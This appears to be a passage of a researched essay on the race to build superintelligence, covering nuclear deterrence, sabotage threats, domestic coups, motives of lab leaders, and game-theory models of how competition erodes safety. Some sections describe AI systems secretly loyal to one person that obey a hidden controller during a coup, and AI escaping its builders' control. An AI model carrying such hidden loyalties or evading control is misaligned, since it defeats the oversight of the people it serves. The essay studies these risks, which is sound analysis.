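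Time is a more practical problem for Fearon's argument. A country can put submarines in lakes or hide more warheads, but doing so may take years. If the leader made decades of military progress in a few months, its opponent might see the danger too late. Fearon accepts that countermeasures would take time and that a scramble to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. His case is therefore stronger if countries start to prepare before anyone has superintelligence.

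Even if he is right, nuclear weapons would not protect everyone, because only nine countries have them. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A country would take enormous risks to prevent its own conquest, but perhaps not to keep a distant island. The leader in AI might therefore win disputed territory without being able to take over a major rival. Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers in fights over territory, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

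### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. If sole possession of a decisive technology were enough for dominance, the United States should have been able to dictate terms during those four years, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

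Instead, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. In February 1948 it backed a Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, and that June it blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States and its allies flew in food and coal for almost a year. The Soviet Union also rejected a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and went on building its own bomb with help from spies inside the American project.

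The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In mid-1948 the United States had only a few dozen bombs, and it would have had to fly them to their targets in propeller planes. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. Americans had just fought a world war, and few wanted another. The United States might have been able to defeat the Soviet Union, but it was unwilling to accept the losses that would have involved.

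In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney distinguishes between a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to win, and an overwhelming advantage, which lets it win with almost no losses. A country with only a decisive advantage may still prefer to leave its rival alone, especially if some of the rival's nuclear weapons might survive an attack.

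But the comparison with AI is imperfect. Atomic bombs could not build more bombs or find Soviet laboratories, whereas superintelligent AI might help its owner produce weapons quickly and stop others from catching up. A more ruthless government might also have used the nuclear monopoly differently. The episode shows that a monopoly does not automatically bring control, but it is weaker evidence of what a determined leader could do with a much larger advantage.

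### Why rivals might not wait

Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace only if leaders believe it still works. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the two sides had many years to develop hotlines and inspections, but Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months.

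*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how willing people are to take risks. In a series of exercises, participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. These were role-plays, and real leaders might be more careful.

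Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a rival's work on AI may look harmless. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so attacking either would be extremely dangerous. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could make a country willing to take a similar risk. AI could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

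Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. But a country that hopes for military dominance has a strong reason to hide its progress, so it is hard to see how the race would stay open.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that countries would sabotage any AI project that seemed close to giving a rival dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. A country might secretly disrupt a rival's training run or, in a more extreme case, bomb its data centres. If every country expected this, none would try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think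 MAIM is already the default situation and that governments should make it more stable.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He supposes the United States is ahead and China sabotages it, but other countries could fill these roles. Russia may have even more reason to sabotage the leader, since it has little hope of winning the race itself.

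| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down | 60% | It might think China was bluffing or move its AI projects underground |

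Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a six-month delay, so his numbers imply at least a 42% chance of such a delay (0.7 × 0.6). The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way.

Sabotage is harder to time than nuclear retaliation because a nuclear strike is a single, obvious event, whereas a lab can add computing power gradually without ever clearly justifying an attack. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter, and that China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage.

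China would also need to know what American labs were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country might miss a breakthrough until it was too late, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. AI that makes algorithms more efficient would make progress harder to detect, because satellite images can show a new data centre but not a better training method.

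Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that trying to dominate others with superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. That may justify the threat, but the sabotage would be no less likely to start a war.

MAIM also gives countries strange incentives. Delaney notes that someone who wanted it to work might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch and interfere. But weak security would also make models easier to steal, and Aschenbrenner fears that a country that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion.

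Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose almost the reverse. They want to make the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. This would reduce the temptation to attack, but also make it harder to stop a country that really was close to dominance.

### Taking power at home

A group that controlled the best AI might gain power by taking over its own country rather than defeating another. Nuclear deterrence offers no protection against such a takeover.

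People who want to seize power normally need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to keep the government running, and enough workers to turn up. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to take power, but the commandos they wanted to storm the Russian parliament refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI could remove this obstacle. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025, quoted by Fearon in the collection by Kreps and colleagues), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects could create an AI workforce that is "singularly loyal" to them. These AIs might control armies of robots and drones, and their loyalty might be hard to detect. A government could therefore buy what looked like an ordinary military system and discover only during a coup that it obeyed someone else.

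If a president orders human soldiers to close the legislature, the order may fail because a few commanders refuse, and word of the plan may leak before it begins. If the army instead consisted of 100,000 robots running copies of one model, whoever controlled the model's instructions would decide for all of them. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that obedient robot soldiers and police would end a dictator's risk of coups and popular rebellions, and that AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent.

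He sees this as a reason for the United States to win the race, because he trusts its constitution to keep power divided. Fearon is less confident in such protections, and argues that if AI could provide godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them. People who believe the winner would gain total dominance therefore have as much reason to worry about who controls AI at home as about whether China gets it first.

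Such a coup would still need machines that can use force. A model that runs on a company's servers can write plans and hack computers, but human soldiers and police can arrest the people who control it. The danger grows as governments give AI control of weapons and administration. A country can reduce the danger by training military AI to refuse illegal orders and by letting several independent groups inspect it. Inspection would be harder if one lab were far ahead, because the government might have no equally capable AI from another supplier to check the lab's work.

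Replacing workers with AI could weaken people's political power more gradually. Governments need workers to produce things and pay taxes, which gives workers some influence even where they can't vote. A general strike can bring down a government that depends on their labour. If AI did most of the work, a ruler could tax the owners of the machines and ignore a strike. This could happen even if several AI companies competed, because rulers would have less need for workers whichever company replaced them.

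### Depending on the winner

The winner could also gain power because others needed its AI. Cursor could do without OpenAI's models because it relied on them so little. But a bank that had replaced nine-tenths of its staff with one company's AI could not quickly rehire those workers, so the AI company could demand much more than a higher price. It might insist on a share of the bank, for example, or tell it to stop lending to a rival lab.

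A single dominant supplier would have similar power over individuals. If most jobs required access to its AI, it could shut someone out of much of the labour market by closing their account.

Countries might find this threat harder to resist than a military one. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but a government is unlikely to threaten nuclear war because a foreign company cut off its hospitals' access to AI. Brundage suggests making access to new chips and large cloud computers conditional on safety standards, with the option of switching off a violator's chips remotely, to enforce rules that countries have agreed on. A dominant country could use the same switch to demand trade concessions or military bases.

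How much the winner could demand from other countries would depend on their alternatives. A country that lost access today could run an open-weight model on its own computers and lose little. The winner would have more power if those models fell years behind or if it also controlled the computers needed to run AI. The United States does not fully control those computers now, because its chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Some of the countries that depend on American AI could therefore withhold supplies that American labs need.

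## Why would people and nations pay almost any price to win?

People compete for a prize partly because they want it and partly because they fear what will happen if somebody else gets it. That fear can make them spend more than the prize is worth.

### How fear of losing raises spending

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every side spends to win but only the winner gets the prize. In a standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a company that does 30% of the spending has a 30% chance.

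Suppose five equal companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each ends up spending 16, for a total of 80. A company that spent 17 would raise its chance of winning from 20% to about 21%, a gain worth roughly the extra 1 it spent, so it has no reason to change. On average, each company wins 20 and spends 16, for a profit of 4.

If every loser also loses 100, perhaps because the winner destroys its existing business, winning leaves a company 200 better off than losing, so each spends twice as much. Together they spend 160 on a prize of 100. Each company has a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 100, and it pays 32 either way, so on average it loses 92. It still competes, because if it stayed out, another company would win and it would lose 100.

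In general, each company spends

(prize + cost of losing) × (number of competitors − 1) ÷ (number of competitors)².

| Competitors | Cost of losing | Each spends | Total spending | Expected result | Result of staying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 80 | +4 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 160 | −92 | −100 |
| 5 | 300 | 64 | 320 | −284 | −300 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 | −50 | −100 |

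The five companies in the second row would all be better off if they agreed to spend only 1 each. Each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and its expected result would improve from −92 to −61. But a company that broke the agreement and spent 24 would win about 86% of the time and could expect to gain 47.

Even so, everyone in this contest has a limit on what they would pay. A company that is 200 better off winning than losing would never spend more than 200 to win. Someone who thinks almost any cost is worth paying must believe that the prize is enormous, that losing would be a disaster, or both.

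The model is harsher than real competition in some ways. It allows only one winner and treats all the spending as wasted, whereas a company that loses the AI race still owns its data centres. It also assumes that someone else's win harms even those who stay out of the race. This is true of Google, because AI threatens its search business whether or not Google builds any. A start-up with no business to lose would not be harmed in this way, unless its founders dread what the winner would do to them personally.

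### Money, status and worse people

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the podcast Access in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived.

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, reportedly made a more extreme remark. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said on the podcast Invest Like the Best in 2024 that Page had "evidently" told people inside Google many times that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. Baker's account is second-hand, and Page had stopped running the company in 2019.

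Harris's account on The Diary Of A CEO is the most dramatic. In his telling, the leaders think that if they don't win the race, someone with worse values will, and "I will be forever a slave to their future". Lost jobs, higher energy prices and security risks seem small to them by comparison.

His account mixes three motives that would lead to different behaviour. Someone who only wants money would slow down if the returns looked poor, and would be just as happy to own shares in the winner. Someone who wants the status of building AGI first would get little comfort from owning those shares. Someone who fears a rival's values doesn't need to win if someone they trust does.

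The financial rewards are easy to document, since the founders and early investors of several labs have become very rich. The evidence about status is mostly gossip. Harris quoted a friend who had interviewed senior people at AI companies and came away thinking that they wanted to meet a being more intelligent than any they had met, and that they found it thrilling "to start an exciting fire". Harris thinks this weakens the fear of disaster, though he is guessing at what other people think. He argues that nobody gains from a nuclear war, but a person whose AI wiped out humanity could still see himself as the creator of its successor.

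There is better evidence that leaders distrust each other. In a 2017 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that Musk feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that OpenAI's other founders feared this too. For the same reason, he wrote, they should not set up OpenAI in a way that would let Musk become a dictator. So the founders doubted that they could trust each other with AGI even while they were still working together.

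OpenAI's 2018 charter fits this motive. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. An organisation that cared only about money or status would have little reason to promise this. But OpenAI has not yet stepped aside for anyone, and it could easily decide that a rival's values are not similar enough.

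Harris also said he had heard that a co-founder of one of the most powerful labs would accept a 20% chance that everybody dies in return for an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett, his host, had heard almost the same story from a friend. Both accounts may come from the same conversation, so they don't necessarily support each other. If the story is true, this person would take the gamble even without a rival, so fear of losing would not be his motive.

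### What the spending proves

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725bn of capital spending for 2026, up from $410bn the year before, according to Financial Times figures cited by Tom's Hardware. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up about $115bn in cash by the end of 2029. That forecast is probably out of date. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although operating losses also include non-cash costs, such as shares for staff.

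The companies could be spending this much without expecting to win everything. A company that thinks customers will rent every chip it buys has good reason to buy many, even if its managers never think about AGI. Anthropic's revenue reached almost $17bn in one quarter, and much of that pays for computing power. The big four also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

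The spending would be evidence of a race for everything only if it exceeded what the companies could hope to earn back in normal ways. If equipment lasts five years, $725bn worth has to bring in $145bn a year just to cover its purchase price, before electricity and staff. That is more than the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their late-2026 rates, but they are not the only customers, and their revenue has been growing quickly. The spending is therefore consistent with either a race for everything or ordinary investment. Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence than Meta's budget because he said what he was afraid of.

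Fear of losing can also be an ordinary business concern. Google would have fought to protect its search business from any technology that threatened it, and investors have often funded years of losses at companies they hoped would dominate a market. The first two rows of the table could describe a contest over search just as well as one over AGI.

### What the United States and China say they want

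In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, called on it to fund a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret programme that built the first atomic bomb. Soon afterwards, Katzke and Futerman observed in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for racing to AGI had not yet changed American military and industrial policy much, and that most politicians wanted to keep a general lead in technology over China.

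The White House described AI as a race in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". The plan aims to remove regulations, build data centres faster and sell American AI abroad. It also encourages open-weight models, which a government would be unlikely to do if it wanted to be the only one with AGI.

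Whether this counts as a race to AGI depends on the definition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country would avoid any rule that slowed its own developers and would try to slow its rivals. The paper also argues that a race needs a finishing line, so there is no "GDP race" even though all countries want more economic growth. By this standard, the Action Plan reads more like industrial policy than a race, although it uses the language of racing.

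China's public plans contain even less about AGI. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by the same year. Neither sets a date for AGI, which fits Harris's view that China mainly wants to put AI to use. In GZERO Media's summary, he calls the American goal a "god in a box" and thinks the United States is competing for the wrong thing. He says that beating China to social media made the United States weaker, so the real contest is over who applies and governs technology better.

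### Is China racing too?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI, and note that the United States has loosened its own limits on chip sales to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight.

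Some people who promote the story gain from it. OpenAI has argued that some American rules, such as restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material, would help China win. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has published an essay that calls Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk" of the technology. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to profit from the response. They accept that some of the story's promoters sincerely believe it. A company's financial interest is a reason to check its claims about China, but it doesn't make them false.

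The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to invest more than $53bn to reach superintelligence, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that he called AGI the company's primary objective. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's plan to argue that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have each built models about as good as the best American models from a few months earlier.

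This shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government does, or that it wants to get there first. The four big American companies planned to spend almost 14 times as much in 2026 alone as the $53bn in Alibaba's plan. But export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying as many advanced chips as they would like, so their lower spending doesn't necessarily mean that China isn't racing.

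China could also be running a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't racing "in public". But Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, since it would need enormous amounts of electricity and many chips and well-known researchers. On the evidence so far, companies in both countries are trying to build AGI, while neither government has consistently prioritised reaching it first over its other goals. That could change quickly, especially if the United States acts as though China were already racing.

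### Why winning might defeat the purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence should be afraid to race. Those reasons are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A country seeking that advantage would have to get past three dangers in turn.

The first is war, because China might attack American data centres before the United States gained the power to disarm it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this:

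- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing either, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, which they think is unlikely to work.
- China might expect to win. But then the race must be very close, and the American lead that was supposed to leave time for safety would not exist.

Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the United States spends a fortune on a lead it can't keep. If they can't, China has more reason to use force.

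The second danger is losing control of the AI, and the more decisive an advantage the AI would give its owner, the greater this danger is. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would also probably have to improve very quickly, because slow progress would give other countries time to keep up or intervene. That speed would leave little time to work out how to control it.

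The third danger is that whoever runs the American AI project could seize power at home. Americans who want to win the race in order to protect democracy from China could then lose their democracy to the people running that project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of the research on keeping AI under control consists of tests for dangerous behaviour. These tests are useful only if developers can stop when a model fails, and a country determined to come first will find it hard to stop. They add that even a perfectly obedient AI would leave other dangers in place, including misuse by its owner, a preventive war, and competition that gradually pushes governments and companies to hand over decisions to machines.

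These arguments are strongest against people who expect total dominance. Someone who expects AI to bring large but ordinary economic gains has less reason to fear a war or a coup, and less reason to accept any sacrifice to win.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

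The difference depends on how a country ranks the outcomes. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country (higher numbers are better).

| View | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own revised values | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
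| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the middle row, holding back gives the same result as racing if the rival holds back, and a worse result if the rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need their further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival holds back 80% of the time when the country does, and 30% of the time when the country races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average, and racing 1.6. They say that only the order of their numbers matters much, so these averages are only examples. Their middle row may also overvalue racing. They lower the value of a race between two countries because of its dangers, but a country that raced alone could also lose control of its AI.

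Roussel and colleagues examine when each kind of dilemma arises. One of them, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, so these critics of racing are not independent of each other. In their model, two countries choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are almost level. In between, there is a trust dilemma, but also a case where more trust would not help, because the leader pauses and the follower races when it sees a chance to overtake.

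The 15% is their own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers whose answers varied widely. They find that a pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller or if there is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

### What if the rival is more careless?

Katzke and Futerman also show how a country that understood the danger might still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and sees a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States also considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will choose to build because that seems the smaller risk.

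People disagree about whether defeat by an enemy would be worse than human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling fears that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Cold War Americans who said "Better dead than Red" took the opposite view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials who share the Cold War view would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI.

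For someone who agrees with Compton, the decision depends on how careful China would be. If Chinese developers also had a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would cut the total risk from 10% to 2%, because there is only a 20% chance that China would build superintelligence. Supporters of racing reply that a careless rival would be worse. In this example, they are right only if China's chance of losing control is above 50%. If China were certain to build superintelligence, that threshold would fall to 10%. Supporters also assume that an American superintelligence would stop China from building another one, and that racing does not raise America's own 10% risk.

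Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think any rival is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on what a country should do if one were. Harris argues that people who say China will build it anyway tend to forget that "it" is an AI nobody knows how to control, and that the Chinese Communist Party values control above almost everything. That is a reason to think China's leaders would want to be careful, though they could misjudge the danger as easily as anyone else.

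Aschenbrenner has a more practical argument for staying ahead. He thinks a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly, or that the Trump administration would use the time that way. Competition between American labs is also a problem. The United States is about seven months ahead of China, but its leading labs are often only weeks apart. If the leading lab stopped for three months to work on safety, it would still be about four months ahead of China, but it would probably fall behind its American competitors.

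## Why does a larger prize lead to less safety?

A lab that would lose its place in the race by spending three months on safety can spend three weeks instead. Researchers have built mathematical models of that choice. The models show when a competitor would cut safety and how that depends on the prize, the number of rivals and what the rivals know about each other, but we can't use them to estimate how dangerous AI is.

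### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

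Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity, meaning how much worse a rival's safe win is for the team than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has two options:

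- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team.
- If it overtakes, it succeeds with probability of almost s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ.

Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore can't afford safety above Δ/e. For a lead of 0.3, this gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
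| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row, and it takes risks only because the second team could otherwise overtake it. In other work, more of the danger comes from the follower. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. A player's position also seemed to matter in the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), though only in an exploratory analysis.

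### How the prize changes the leader's choice

A large prize has the same effect on safety as hatred of a rival. Suppose a team values a world where a rival has won safely at 100, winning adds a prize of 100, and a disaster is worth 0. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, the team's enmity is the prize divided by the total value of winning, or 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. At that level of enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster.

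If the prize rises to 300, enmity rises to 0.75 and the risk to 60%. If the prize is less than about 43, the leader can be completely safe. Enmity stays below 1 however large the prize is, so the risk stays below 70%. People who think defeat would be as bad as extinction have an enmity of 1, even if all they expect to gain from winning is avoiding defeat.

The formula also implies that a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The top AI models have often scored too closely on Epoch AI's index to be ranked reliably, yet the labs still test their models before release. Either the labs' enmity is very low or something the formula leaves out, such as customers or the law, makes them more careful.

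### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

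s = µ ÷ (e × n).

Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win. It therefore has less to lose by making a victory more dangerous. With µ set to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
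| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the first two rows, where enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. This contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises the more teams know about each other. But with two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ set to 2, the risk is higher when teams know both capabilities (42%) than when they know only their own (33%).

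Extra teams can also occasionally reduce the risk, but only if skill matters much more than caution. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. People who call AI winner-take-all expect a small lead to have this effect. The researchers also find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. They add that a team may race because it wrongly thinks it is behind, and that openness can prevent this.

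### How carelessness spreads

Armstrong and colleagues look for choices that no team would want to change, given what the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most. Safe developers work at normal speed and pay for precautions, while unsafe ones work faster but may lose everything they have earned. Developers can earn a small benefit in each round of the race and a large prize at the end.

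In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the other benefits and costs. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of losing everything. The table shows each developer's average earnings per round, if two safe developers who share the prize earn 1 each.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 1.2 | 0.6 |

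An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2, and does so 1.5 times as fast, which would earn it 3 per round. But it has only a 40% chance of keeping its earnings, so it earns 1.2 on average. Two unsafe developers share the prize and average 0.6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe behaviour spreads.

If unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group earn more by being safe when the risk that unsafe behaviour ruins a developer exceeds 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads only when that risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). At 1.5 times the speed, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour tends to spread even though it leaves all developers worse off. Above 78%, ruin is so likely that few developers copy unsafe behaviour.

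Below 33%, unsafe behaviour spreads and also earns the group more. Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety there would reduce welfare, but they measure welfare by what the developers earn. They get similar results when a setback also hits the other competitors. Neither version includes harm to people outside the race, so a risk that looks worthwhile for the developers could still do everyone else far more harm than good.

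A longer race weakens the incentive to be fast because it spreads the prize over more rounds. In the main example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and the benefit in each round is worth 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, so developers gain more by being fast. Over a million rounds, it averages only 0.01 per round, so protecting the benefit from each round matters more. With a 60% risk, unsafe developers dominate the short race, while safe ones take over in the long race.

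A belief that AGI is near could therefore weaken safety even if the belief is wrong. If two labs want the prize equally, the one that expects the race to end in two years has more reason to cut corners than the one that expects it to take 30.

### Risk that falls on others

A developer that wins by cutting safety gets the prize, but others share the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two incentives. Its model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5% share, so a slower lab has more time to learn how to make each new AI system safe.

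A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three labs. A lab that speeds up considers only the danger to its own third of that value. Speeding up also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab and maximises their combined payoff.

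| What the labs face | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for being first, but each lab still ignores the danger to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A race in which each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

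The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing only the reward for being first would lower it by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. But if each lab already counted the danger to the others, removing that reward would contribute only 39% of the total. The average of the two figures attributes about 65% of the reduction to removing the reward. Its share depends on which incentive is removed first because the two multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger behaves as though every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large.

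Gan expresses the labs' choice as the amount of danger that an extra month must remove before they will accept the delay. He measures it in hazard, which adds up over the period, so that a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. For racing labs, the requirement is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

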